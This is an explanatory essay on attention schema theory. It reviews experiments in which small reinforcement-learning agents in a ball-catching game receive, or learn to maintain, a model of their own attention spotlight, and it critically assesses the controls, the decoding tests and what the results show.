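# Experiments that give artificial agents a model of their own attention

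## What an attention schema is and how it can be tested in an artificial agent

Attention schema theory (AST) aims to explain how the brain controls its attention and why people believe they are conscious. The neuroscientists Michael Graziano and Sabine Kastner proposed it in 2011, and Graziano has developed it since. According to AST, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, much as it builds one of the body. The brain uses this schema to direct attention, and people's claims to be aware of things are based on the information in it.

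Psychologists have looked for signs of an attention schema in human behaviour and in brain scans. Since 2017, and mostly since 2021, researchers have also built a model of attention into artificial agents, programs that act in a simulated environment and learn from the results, to see what difference it makes. They can remove this model with a line or two of code and leave the rest of the agent unchanged, which nobody can do with the attention schema in a person's brain, if there is one.

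### Attention and the brain's model of it

Attention here means selecting some signals over others. The senses deliver far more than the brain can process in depth, so it strengthens some signals and suppresses their competitors. The strengthened signals then have more influence on memory, decisions and action. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention more broadly as the flexible control of limited computational resources, a definition that also fits machines. Psychologists often describe visual attention as a spotlight, which a person can move to the edge of the visual field while keeping their eyes still. Some of the simulations implement this spotlight as a movable window in a noisy visual field, and the noise disappears inside the window.

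A sudden flash can attract a person's attention, or the person can direct it on purpose. AST is mainly about the second case. *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues, 2020) compares the two cases to an arm that something bumps and an arm that reaches for a cup, since only the reaching arm needs a model to guide it.

That model of the arm is part of the body schema, the brain's running record of the body's shape, position and movement. Errors in this record disrupt movement. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes what happens when something nudges the hand towards a cup and the body schema doesn't register the change. The reach starts from the wrong place, goes too far and may knock the cup over. If the arm is numb and out of sight, the brain has trouble even holding it still. The body schema is also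 crude. It leaves out where muscles attach to bone, because picking up a cup doesn't require that information, and it can still include a limb that has been amputated, which the person feels as a phantom limb.

An attention schema would be the same kind of model, but of attention. It would leave out neurons, synapses and the competition between signals, and keep what helps to control attention. It is also distinct from any representation of the attended item. When attention is on an apple, the schema contains the information that attention is there and how firmly, while the information that the apple is red and round is part of vision.

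An attention schema can have two parts. A descriptive model represents the present state of attention, including where it is now. A predictive model covers what comes next. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) includes in the predictive model both how attention is likely to change and how its state will affect decisions, emotion, memory and behaviour. A program already stores the position of its simulated spotlight of attention, so an experimenter can copy that position into the agent's input. This is a supplied schema, and it is usually only descriptive. Predictions are harder to supply. The agent generally has to acquire them in training, as a learned schema, and the experimenter then has to show that it has done so.

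### Three claims that can come apart

AST combines three claims, which Wilterson and colleagues list separately. The control claim is that an attention schema helps a system control its own attention. The social claim is that a system can use the same kind of model to represent others' attention and so predict what they will do. The awareness claim is that people say and believe they have subjective experience because of what their attention schema contains. The schema depicts attention as something that takes hold of objects and makes them vivid, but omits the physical mechanism behind it, so a brain that relies on this model will conclude that it has a non-physical inner experience.

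The control claim and the awareness claim together predict that when a person's schema fails to register their attention to an item, they will be unable to report awareness of the item or control that attention. Graziano and Webb cite an experiment by McCormick in which a cue on one side of a screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other side. Participants could move their attention away from the cue when they were aware of it, but when they were unaware of it, their attention stayed on the cue's side and their performance suffered.

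An agent that makes no reports about itself can test only the control half of that prediction, and success there does not by itself support the other half. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, a 2026 paper that uses AST as its worked example, treats the claim that the schema's contents are the information behind judgments of awareness as a second inference that needs its own support. The social claim is also separate. A network might use a schema to control its attention but not to deal with a partner, or predicting its own attention might make it a better partner without improving its own performance. Each experiment should therefore be labelled with the claim it tests.

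### Does a good controller need a model?

The control claim rests on an engineering principle that a good controller contains a model of what it controls. The source usually cited for this principle is a theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that the state and response jointly determine. The best regulators keep outcomes as consistent as possible, which means they minimize the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these regulators responds according to a fixed mapping from the system's states to its own actions.

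The proof starts by supposing that a best regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in response to the same state. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more uniform, so the regulator could not have been among the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. All but one of them can then be dropped, leaving a single response for each state.

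Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because "model" here means only that the regulator's actions track the system's states by a rule. A lookup table would qualify. The theorem also allows for regulators that perform equally well without being models, which Conant and Ashby set aside as unnecessarily complex. For that reason, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, deny that the original proof strictly establishes its stated conclusion. They prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. Under this theorem, an observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as inputs arrive. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the system.

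*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reach a sufficiently diverse range of multi-step goals, and performs within a set margin of the best possible, then its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

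None of this establishes that controlling attention requires an attention schema, because all these theorems allow the model to be spread through a network's connections, with no separate part that represents attention. Graziano argues that the human brain must have an attention schema because it controls attention well, but that conclusion is stronger than the proofs support. A weaker claim is that a separate model of attention makes control easier to learn, or more reliable once learned. Experiments would have to settle this, and an artificial agent is a reasonable place to run them.

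### Networks, rewards and key-value attention

The agents are artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit weights its inputs, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards and penalties instead of labelled answers. For example, it might gain points when its spotlight covers a moving ball and lose points when it does not, and it has to learn from the score alone which way to move the spotlight.

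A spotlight is one form of artificial attention. The form that matters most in current AI is key-value attention, the mechanism of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and computes three lists of numbers for each piece: a query, a key and a value. To update one piece, it compares that piece's query with the keys of all the pieces, and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. In a formula, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V:

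softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each entry of QKᵀ is the match between one query and one key, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, stops long lists from producing huge matches. Softmax then raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total, which gives the attention scores, positive numbers that add up to 1.

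In a small example, three items have keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and values 10, 20 and 30. If the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), the matches are 4, 2 and 0. Since d is 4, dividing by √d halves them to 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into attention scores of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first item therefore has the most weight in the output, which is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 30, or about 14.2. If the query changes to (1, −1, 1, −1), the scores become roughly 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787, so the third item has the most weight and the output rises to about 26.8.

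*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* describes attention as a dynamic selection of information on top of the static selection that the trained weights perform. Attention can change what is selected without changing the weights. The paper describes an attention schema as a further layer on top of attention.

How closely artificial attention resembles attention in a brain is disputed. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, grant that the mechanisms may be quite different, but base the comparison on a shared principle, that both select some features to have more influence on later processing. That seems fair, but one difference matters for the claim that a schema helps control attention. An attention spotlight keeps its position from one moment to the next, and the agent moves it by choosing an action, so a record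 of the position is clearly useful. A standard transformer computes its attention scores afresh from the current input and has no separate mechanism for controlling them. Testing a schema there requires adding one, such as a small network that takes the scores as input and switches some of them off.

### What the experiment needs, and what each comparison can show

An experiment on the control claim needs an agent that can control its attention and has a schema representing that attention. It also needs a task that the agent cannot do well without controlling its attention. Otherwise, we learn little if the schema makes no difference. Finally, the experiment needs a comparison with an agent that has no schema or a corrupted one. Most of the disagreement about what these studies establish stems from the researchers' choice of comparison.

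The simplest test is ablation, which means training the agent with its schema, then switching the schema off and measuring performance again. A drop in performance shows that the trained agent relied on the schema, but not that it needed one, since a network will come to rely on almost any informative input that is present throughout training. If the schema is a map that marked the spotlight's position at every training step, blanking it removes information but also gives the agent an input it has never seen and has not learned to handle. Ablation is then partly an out-of-distribution test (a test under conditions unlike those of training), and the size of the drop reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input.

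Training a second agent without the schema from the start removes the unfamiliarity. This comparison shows whether a schema helps a network of a given size learn the task in a given amount of training. A larger network or longer training might close the gap, as Wilterson and Graziano (2021) concede about their own agent in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*. If the agent without a schema could not have worked out the state of its attention from its other inputs, the experiment shows only that an agent does worse when it lacks information it needs.

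Random content controls for another difference, which is that the agent with a schema has more inputs and connections. Both agents have the same architecture, but one receives random numbers in place of the schema's inputs throughout training and testing. Any difference in performance must then come from the content. The true schema may help, but the noise may also slow learning, and a third agent with constant inputs could separate the two effects. Another version replays a schema recorded in a different episode, which looks normal at every step but is wrong about the agent's present attention. When used only at test time, the replay avoids giving the agent an unfamiliar blank map, but it feeds the agent false information, like the body schema that did not register the nudge to the hand. No version of random content rules out the possibility that the true schema helps by providing information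 about something other than attention. For example, once an agent tracks a ball well, a map of its spotlight also shows roughly where the ball is.

Learned schemas are also hard to test because the changes used to train them can improve a network by themselves. Researchers usually add some layers and an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that penalises errors in predicting the attention scores. The network then minimises the task error plus some fraction of the prediction error. The extra layers can help by themselves, so a fair control has the same number of parameters. The extra objective can help too. Farrell and colleagues describe experiments by Premakumar and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the activity of their own inner layers and found that the networks became simpler and more regular. A network that learns to predict its attention might improve for that reason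 alone, without using the prediction to control anything. To isolate the effect of the attention schema, researchers would need to compare the network with one of equal size that learns, at equal weight, to predict some other part of its own activity.

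## Giving an agent a ready-made model of its attention: the 2021 catch experiment

*A neurologically inspired network model for Graziano's attention schema theory for consciousness* (van den Boogaard, Treur and Turpijn, 2017) describes an early computer model of AST. The model is a temporal-causal network, a set of states, such as sensory impressions and goals, whose activation levels change over time as they influence one another. In the simulated scenario, a hunter imagines a prey animal and attends to it so as to catch it. Shortly afterwards, the hunter imagines a predator and has to attend to that so as to avoid it. As predicted, control of attention suffered in the simulations when the hunter attended to something without being aware of it, and also when only sensory signals drove attention, with no influence from goals.

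A simulation like this can show that a theory is precise enough to run on a computer and that its parts work together as intended. It is much weaker evidence that controlling attention requires a schema, because the modellers decide in advance which states influence which. If they make control depend on awareness, removing awareness will impair control. Evidence that a schema is useful has to come from a system that could have controlled its attention without one.

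Wilterson and Graziano built an agent that started with random connections and learned a simple video game by trial and error, either with a supplied attention schema or without one. Training determined whether and how the agent would use the schema. The extra input might have helped the agent, made no difference, or slowed its learning by giving a small network more information to process.

### The game

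The agent has to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The ball is a single black pixel moving through a field of 10 × 10 pixels, each of which is either black (on) or grey (off). Noise makes the ball hard to follow, because at every step each pixel without the ball has a 50% chance of turning black.

The spotlight is a noise-free square of 3 × 3 pixels. If the ball is inside it, the agent sees one black pixel and eight grey ones. If the ball is elsewhere, all nine are grey. A ball outside the spotlight is one black pixel among about forty others. The bottom row of the field is also noise-free and shows the paddle, which is three pixels wide.

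The supplied schema is a second array of 10 × 10 pixels below the visual field. It shows a black 3 × 3 square on a grey background, always in the same position as the spotlight in the field above. The array does not show the ball. It is a purely descriptive model, with no information about what the spotlight does for vision. Wilterson and Graziano compare the paddle's row to the descriptive part of the body schema, since it shows the agent the position of its one movable limb.

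Each game lasts ten steps. The program randomly picks one of the ten columns for the ball to start in and one for it to land in, which may be the same. The ball drops one row per step, moving diagonally until it is directly above its landing place and then straight down. For example, a ball that starts in column 2 and lands in column 6 makes four diagonal moves and then five vertical ones. The change in direction can come at any point, so the agent has to keep watching the ball to work out where it will land.

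At the first step, the program places the spotlight over the ball, much as a sudden movement attracts a person's attention. At every step after that, the agent moves the spotlight one pixel in any of eight directions and the paddle one pixel left or right. Neither can stay where it is unless it is pushing against an edge.

The agent gains 0.5 points for every step on which the spotlight contains the ball and loses 0.5 for every step on which it does not. At the end it gains 2 points for a catch or loses 2 for a miss, so a perfect game earns 7. These rules make it easy to turn scores back into behaviour. If the spotlight contains the ball on n of the ten steps, the tracking score is

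0.5n − 0.5(10 − n) = n − 5

and if the agent catches a proportion p of the balls, its average catch score is

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

A tracking score of zero therefore means that the agent tracks the ball on five steps out of ten, and a catch score of zero means that it catches half the balls. An agent that ignored the ball would catch 30% and score −0.8, because the paddle covers three of the ten columns.

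### The network and its training

The agent learned by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that researchers at Google DeepMind had used to train networks on video games. The network estimates, for each action open to the agent, how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training shifts the estimate for that move towards the target

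r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest estimate for any action a′ in that situation. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose that a move keeps the ball in the spotlight and earns 0.5 points, that the highest estimate for the next step is 3, and that γ is 1. The target is then 3.5. Over many games, the points at the end of a game come to affect the estimates for moves near its beginning. To make sure that it tried different options, the agent also made random choices about a fifth of the time.

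The network had three layers of 200 units, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Wilterson and Graziano gave the agent a short-term memory that kept every frame of the current game. The field and the schema had 100 pixels each, which made 2,000 inputs over ten steps. The agent had to learn from the pixels and the points which pixels were neighbours, that they formed two separate arrays, and that it could move a paddle.

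Training ran for 1,500 rounds, for a total of 150,000 training games and 300,000 test games. In each round, the agent learned from 100 games and then played 200 test games without learning. The test games were split into four groups of 50, two for tracking and two for catching. For each task, one group used normal conditions and the other usually had some part of the agent switched off. The whole procedure was repeated to give five runs, each starting from different random connections. The five networks differed very little, so a lucky or unlucky start does not explain the results. However, all five had the same size, layout and learning method, so their agreement does not show how a different kind of network would perform.

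### Three experiments

The first experiment showed that the agent could learn the game and that it used its spotlight. With the schema present throughout, the tracking score rose from below zero to about 3.5 out of 5, meaning the ball was in the spotlight for an average of 8.5 of the ten steps. The catch score approached 0.8 out of 2, so the agent caught about 70% of the balls. During some of the test games, Wilterson and Graziano then filled the spotlight with the same noise as the rest of the field. The agent could still move the spotlight, and the schema still showed its position, but both scores fell sharply.

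The spotlight removes four or five black pixels from every frame, which makes the field less noisy overall. A control experiment tested whether this alone explained the improvement by removing five noise pixels at random from anywhere in the field and leaving the spotlight full of noise. The tracking score peaked at about 0.5, much the same as with no noise removed, so the agent had benefited from having a clear area that it could move.

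In the second experiment, the agent trained with the schema and then played some of the test games with every pixel of the schema turned grey. The spotlight still worked normally, but the agent became much worse at both tracking and catching. The article shows both drops as curves and describes performance as "greatly reduced". The trained agent evidently relied on the schema, though some of the drop may have occurred because an all-grey schema was unfamiliar.

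The third experiment, which Wilterson and Graziano call the central one, avoids this problem. The schema was grey throughout training, so the agent could never come to depend on it. Its tracking score still reached only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of ten, and its catching was also poor. Performance fell further when the researchers filled the spotlight with noise in the test games, so the agent must have learned to make some use of what it saw there.

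The rules of the game allow a stricter reading of that 0.4, because they let us calculate how well a fixed routine would do on average across all 100 combinations of starting and landing columns. A spotlight that moves straight down at every step would contain the ball on about 4.5 steps, mostly because some balls fall almost straight. One that moves straight down once and then diagonally towards whichever side wall was farther away at the start would contain it on about 5.9 steps, although its path doesn't depend on where the ball goes after the first step. At the other extreme, a spotlight that moves down at every step, and also sideways towards the ball whenever the ball is left or right of its centre, never loses the ball.

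| Agent or routine | Tracking score (maximum 5) | Steps with the ball in the spotlight (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ball by the simple rule | 5 | 10 |
| Agent trained and tested with the schema | about 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Fixed routine, diagonally towards the farther wall | about 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Agent trained with the schema, only scattered noise removed at test | about 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Agent trained and tested without the schema | about 0.4 | 5.4 |
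| Fixed routine, straight down | about −0.5 | 4.5 |

Without the schema, the agent did slightly worse than a routine that hardly looks at the ball. It had barely learned to track, whereas with the schema it tracked well. The effect is large, and the five networks differed so little that it is clearly real for this design. The table also shows that the network was a limited learner, because even with the schema and 150,000 games it did not find a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

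### Was the agent just missing information?

The obvious objection is that the schema gave the agent its spotlight's location, which the agent needed in order to steer the spotlight. On this view, the third experiment shows only that withholding necessary information makes a task impossible. Even the notes to the published data and code for *The Attention Schema Theory in an Artificial Neural Network Agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) describe the schema as giving the agent secondary information about the spotlight's location.

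Wilterson and Graziano reply that the agent could already locate its attention by finding the spotlight, which is a clear patch in a noisy visual field. The schema only repeats this information in a more explicit form. They add that the repetition could have hurt performance, since it gave a limited network another 100 signals per step to process.

They are right that the information was present. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues later trained a separate network to locate the spotlight in a modified version of the game (*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, 2024). Given only the visual field, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. An agent with memory could in principle do better, because the spotlight moves only one pixel per step and earlier frames therefore narrow down its possible current positions.

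Even when information is present in principle, its usefulness to a small network depends on how much work it takes to extract. If being present in principle were enough, the agent wouldn't need a spotlight either. The ball's pixel is always black, while any other noisy pixel is black only half the time, so the chance of finding five black pixels in a row along a path the ball did not take is 1 in 32. A perfect observer who remembered every frame could therefore rule out most of the wrong paths and follow the ball through the noise. The network did not do this, and it performed badly as soon as noise filled its spotlight.

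The schema makes the ball much easier to detect. Above the paddle's row, a pixel that is black in both arrays must be the ball, because the spotlight contains no noise. A single unit can detect this by adding the two inputs and responding only when both are on. Without the schema, the network has to recognise a black pixel in an otherwise clear patch, which can be in any of 64 positions. A fully connected network has to learn this separately for each position. The task would probably be much easier for convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector everywhere in an image, and they might benefit less from a schema.

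This way of finding the ball also complicates the interpretation. The schema is supposed to help the agent control its attention, but it also helps the agent see, by indicating which part of the visual field is reliable. Wilterson and Graziano point out that the schema contains no information about the ball. It's true that the array depicts only the spotlight of attention, but while tracking succeeds, the spotlight's position also indicates where the ball is. Even at the first step, the schema shows almost exactly which column the ball is in, because the spotlight starts on the ball.

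If the agent received only the nine pixels inside the spotlight, it could see whether the ball was left or right of centre and follow it without knowing where the spotlight was. It would need the location only to line up the paddle. In the actual game, the agent needs the location for tracking too, because it receives the clear pixels mixed in with the noisy ones. The schema may therefore help tracking as much because of how the game presents the field as because of anything general about controlling attention.

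The agent's memory stored what it saw but not what it did. The spotlight's position is determined by where it started and how it moved, so an agent that remembered its own moves could have tracked the spotlight without a schema array or a clear patch. A defender of AST could fairly reply that tracking the spotlight this way amounts to building an attention schema. On that view, the experiment tests whether the agent can build the descriptive model for itself, and the agent without a schema had to do so from noisy pixels alone.

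The experiments also did not include a schema with the wrong content, either random or replayed from another game. The array was either correct or entirely grey. A square in random positions would probably not have raised the tracking score by three points, but a replay at test time would have helped to explain the drop in the second experiment.

Wilterson and Graziano do not claim that every agent needs a schema, and they allow that longer training or a larger network might have made up for the lack of one. This is a serious possibility, because even the successful agent fell far short of the simple rule. They conclude that a schema makes attention drastically easier to control, and the third experiment supports this for a small, fully connected network on this task. They tested only one network size and one length of training, so their results cannot establish the stronger claim that control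 is impossible without a schema.

### What the agent received and what it had to learn

The experimenters supplied only the descriptive part of an attention schema. The array showed where the spotlight was, and the memory recorded where it had been. Nothing in the input indicated where the spotlight would go after a given move, or that having the ball inside it was worth points.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agent learned a predictive part of the model on its own. They reason that to perform as well as it did, it must have learned some of the relationships between its attention, its possible moves, the ball's path and the reward, and stored them in its connections. They conclude that the predictive part builds on the descriptive one, since the agent without the array could not learn those relationships effectively.

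This is an inference from the agent's success, because the three experiments measured only points. The agent could succeed without much prediction. Moving the spotlight down and towards whichever side of it the ball is on keeps the ball in view for the whole game, and this rule uses only the present frame. An agent that followed it would need to learn which move suits which situation, but would not need to represent what its attention will do next. Q-learning does train the network to estimate the future reward from each action, so in one sense the network contains predictions about the consequences of moving its spotlight. But these are estimates of points, and they need not include any expectation about where the spotlight will be or what the agent will see there.

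One way to look for a predictive model directly would be to train a second network to predict the spotlight's next few positions from the agent's inner layers, then check whether it does better than it could from the current position alone. Whether the agent has such a model also matters because Wilterson and Graziano rely partly on what it has supposedly learned about the effects of attention when they answer "yes and no" to the question of whether it is conscious.

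They also acknowledge that the agent's attention is simple. Its spotlight has a fixed size and sharp edges, removes all noise, and moves one pixel at a time. Human attention fades towards its edges, varies in strength and size, and can perhaps divide between several places. People can also attend to a colour, a sound or a memory, none of which has a position on a grid. A schema of human attention would have to represent much more than a location and would be far harder to supply by hand. A brain also has no stored coordinates to copy, so if it has an attention schema, it has to build one from its own signals. In the game that Piefke and colleagues adapted, the square in the second array no longer follows the spotlight automatically, and the agent has to learn where to move it.

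## Letting an agent learn its own attention schema, and when it needs one

In the 2021 game, the program updated the schema. Piefke and colleagues asked whether an agent would learn to maintain a schema itself, and when it would benefit from one.

They kept the second array, with its black 3 × 3 square, in the agent's input but cut the connection between the square and the spotlight. The square starts each game in the same position as the spotlight. After that, the agent chooses the square's moves separately from those of the spotlight and the paddle. The square's position earns no points, so the agent could ignore the square or use it for something unrelated to attention. If the square came to reflect the spotlight's position, it would be because this had proved useful in training, and the agent would have a learned schema.

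### Changes to the game and the agent

The spotlight and the square now each have three possible moves (down, down-left and down-right). The ball also drops one row per step, so the spotlight cannot fall behind it, and the agent only has to get the column right.

Piefke and colleagues replaced deep Q-learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer form of reinforcement learning that trains two networks. One network, the actor, chooses the moves, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. When a move leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it, but limits how far the actor can change in one update. The actor had four layers and the critic three, with 1,000 units in each layer, whereas Wilterson and Graziano had used three layers of 200 units.

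Most importantly, Piefke and colleagues removed the agent's memory of earlier frames, to save computation. Their agent receives only the present frame, so it has no record of where its spotlight started or how it has moved since, unless the square provides one.

They trained one agent at each of five noise levels, where the noise level is the probability that a pixel outside the spotlight turns black (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). Each agent trained until it averaged more than 5.95 points out of a possible 6, then played 2,000 new games.

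### Results at 50% noise

The maximum tracking score is now 4. Each step is worth half a point, so eight steps count, and an agent that has the ball in its spotlight on n of them scores n − 4. The scoring for catches is unchanged. The table shows the scores at 50% noise, the level Wilterson and Graziano used, and the behaviour each score implies.

| Agent | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Steps with the ball in the spotlight (of 8) | Catch score (maximum 2) | Balls caught |
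|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to move the square | 3.74 | 7.7 | 1.73 | 93% |
| Supplied schema, as in 2021 | 3.73 | 7.7 | 1.77 | 94% |
| Learned to move the square, random moves at test | 0.93 | 4.9 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Trained without the second array | −0.39 | 3.6 | −0.84 | 29% |
| Learned to move the square, square removed at test | −0.82 | 3.2 | −0.89 | 28% |

The agent that trained without the array learned almost nothing. A paddle that ignored the ball would catch it 30% of the time, and a spotlight that dropped straight down in every game would contain the ball on between three and four of the eight steps. This agent trained for as many rounds as the successful one, but Piefke and colleagues report that it had not reached their criterion by then, so it might have improved with more training.

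Removing the square from the trained agent gives it an unfamiliar input, as blanking the schema did in 2021. Piefke and colleagues consider it fairer to leave the square in place and move it at random. The input then looks normal, but the score still falls from 3.74 to 0.93. That drop doesn't measure only the loss of useful information, because a square in the wrong place also misleads the agent. However, a random square still starts in the right place and moves down one row per step, so it always shows the spotlight's row. That may be why the agent did better with a random square than with none.

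The learned square did as well as the supplied schema. Both agents were close to the maximum, though, so an exact copy of the spotlight could not have done much better. A harder game might have shown a difference between them.

All of these results come from a single agent per condition. The confidence intervals are narrow (3.70 to 3.79 for the first tracking score), but they reflect only the variation between games played by the same agent. A second agent, starting from different random connections, might have learned to use its square differently. Wilterson and Graziano trained five networks for this reason. Differences of three or four points are unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, but smaller differences, including those between noise levels, could be. The agent that reached 5.95 points in training also averaged only 5.47 in the new games, and this gap is unexplained.

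### Reading the spotlight's position from the square

The scores show that the agent relied on the square. To test whether the square had anything to do with attention, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network, the same size as the actor, to decode the spotlight's position from part of the agent's input. They then measured how often it was right on data it had not trained on. The spotlight's centre can be in any of 64 places, so guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

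The decoding network found the spotlight 61% of the time from the second array alone, but it also succeeded 40% of the time in a control where the square moved at random, which weakens the first result as evidence of a schema. The square and the spotlight start together and drop together, so even a randomly moving square shows the spotlight's row and, in the early steps, often its column. When the network had to find only the column, it was right 60% of the time with the learned moves and 40% with random ones, against 12.5% by guessing. What the agent learned therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points, and the rest comes from the designers' choices about where the square would start and how it could move.

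The agent did not keep an exact copy of the spotlight's position, though it could easily have done so by always giving the square and the spotlight the same move. Piefke and colleagues plotted the square's column against the spotlight's and found no one-to-one match. In a sample game, the square drifts away while the spotlight stays on the ball.

Their explanation is that a hint was enough. The decoding network found the spotlight 60% of the time from the image alone, by looking for a clear patch, and 81% of the time from the image and the second array together. Suppose the image contains two clear patches, one on the left and one on the right. The agent then needs only to know which side its spotlight is on, and a square two columns off can still indicate that. The 81% also suggests that the two sources complement each other. If their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right in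 1 − 0.40 × 0.39, or 84%, of cases. If the square only repeated what the image showed, adding it would hardly have raised the figure above 60%.

A theorem from 2026 helps to explain why training would stop at a hint. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent that has to bet on what will happen next. Two different histories can end in the same observation, although the right bet is different in each. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the two histories, the agent has to bet the same way in both, and will do badly in at least one. Suppose that the right bet wins with a probability of at least ½ + γ in each case, and that the two histories are equally common. The agent's average regret, the share of its achievable success that it gives up, is then at least

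2γ / (1 + 2γ).

For example, if the right bet wins 90% of the time, γ is 0.4. An agent that cannot tell the histories apart wins 50% of its bets on average, so its regret is 0.4/0.9, or 44%.

The same reasoning applies to the catch game, which involves moves instead of bets. Two games can produce the same image with two clear patches, while the spotlight is on the left in one game and on the right in the other. An agent without memory must make the same choice in both. To do better, it needs something that distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't need to distinguish cases where the same move is right or where the image already shows which move is right. Nayebi writes that no such theorem can force an agent to make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals". An exact copy of the spotlight would contain many such distinctions.

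### How the value of a schema depends on noise

If the square serves to resolve ambiguity in the image, it should be most useful when the spotlight is hard to find. Piefke and colleagues tested this by comparing the five noise levels. At each level, they measured the square's usefulness by how many points the agent lost when the square moved at random. They measured how hard the spotlight was to find by how much worse the decoding network did without the second array.

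A short calculation, which is not in their article, shows what to expect. The spotlight is a patch of nine pixels with at most one black pixel, the ball. A patch elsewhere will look the same if the noise happens to turn no more than one of its pixels black. At noise level p, the probability of that is

(1 − p)⁹ + 9p(1 − p)⁸

and multiplying it by the 63 other positions gives the average number of false spotlights in a frame.

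| Noise level | Chance that another patch looks clear | False spotlights per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | about 19 |
| 50% | 2% | about 1.2 |
| 75% | 0.01% | less than 0.01 |

These figures are too low because they treat every other patch as pure noise, whereas the patches next to the spotlight share up to six of its clear pixels and so look clear much more often. Still, the estimate for 50% noise fits the decoding result quite well. An observer who chose at random among the patches that looked clear would find the real spotlight about 57% of the time, and the decoding network did so 60% of the time. The agreement is partly luck, because the network could also use where the spotlight tends to be, which would offset the confusion between neighbouring patches.

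The calculation predicts that the spotlight should be much harder to find at 25% noise than at 50% or above, and Piefke and colleagues found the same. Training also took longer when the spotlight was harder to find. The agent needed 11,486 rounds to reach the criterion at 25% noise, 5,797 at 50%, 5,090 at 75% and only 222 at 100%, where the spotlight is obvious because everything outside it is black.

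With no noise, the count of false spotlights is misleading. Every patch without the paddle looks clear, so the agent can't use noise to locate the spotlight. But it can see the ball anywhere, and a trained agent keeps its spotlight on the ball, so the ball's position shows roughly where the spotlight is. Training took only 379 rounds, and random moves of the square did less harm than at 50% noise.

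However, the square was most useful at 50% noise, while the spotlight was hardest to find at 25%. Piefke and colleagues say that usefulness and difficulty varied together, which is loosely true, since both were higher in the middle of the range. The mismatch may be partly because a schema's value also depends on how much the agent needs its spotlight. At 25% noise, the field contains about half as many black pixels that could be mistaken for the ball as at 50%, so the agent can learn more from the area outside the spotlight. But only one agent was trained per noise level, so the two agents may just have differed in how much they came to rely on the square.

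Piefke and colleagues conclude that a schema emerges where attention is "both important and difficult to track". This claim is narrower than Wilterson and Graziano's and more informative, because it predicts when a schema will be useless. It leaves open whether the brain's attention meets those conditions. Piefke and colleagues point out that the brain's attention, unlike their agent's, suppresses signals outside the spotlight, which might make the spotlight easier to locate. Distracting objects outside the spotlight might make it harder to locate.

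### Is the square just a memory?

A simpler description is that the agent gained an external memory. It had no memory of its own, and Piefke and colleagues gave it an object that it could move and would see again at the next step. Such an object can store any kind of information, not only information about attention.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used this method for decades. Peshkin and colleagues (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, studied an agent that responded only to its latest observation. They added a few memory bits to that observation and gave the agent extra actions that changed them. With enough bits, the best policy for such an agent is as good as any policy with an internal memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, used the same arrangement, with one action for the environment and one for the memory at every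 step, and found forms of external memory that worked better in practice than bits. The square closely resembles these external memories. Its row works as a clock, and its centre can be in any of eight columns, so the column can store about three bits. The agent has to change these bits gradually because the square moves at most one column at a time.

Whether this counts against a schema depends on what the agent stores. If it uses the square to keep a running total of its spotlight's moves, that memory is also the descriptive part of an attention schema, much as a body schema may depend on remembering where the arm was a moment ago.

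The square could plausibly record the ball's position rather than the spotlight's. The agent sees one frame at a time, in which the ball is one black pixel among about fifty. If the square marked roughly where the ball was at the last step, the agent would only have to search a few pixels in the next row. Such a record would be useful even without a spotlight, and it would be a model of the target, not of attention. The decoding test cannot rule out this explanation, because the spotlight and the ball are in nearly the same place whenever tracking succeeds. The supplied schema raised the same problem, but there the experimenters had at least tied the square to the spotlight, whereas here the agent learned for itself what the square would track.

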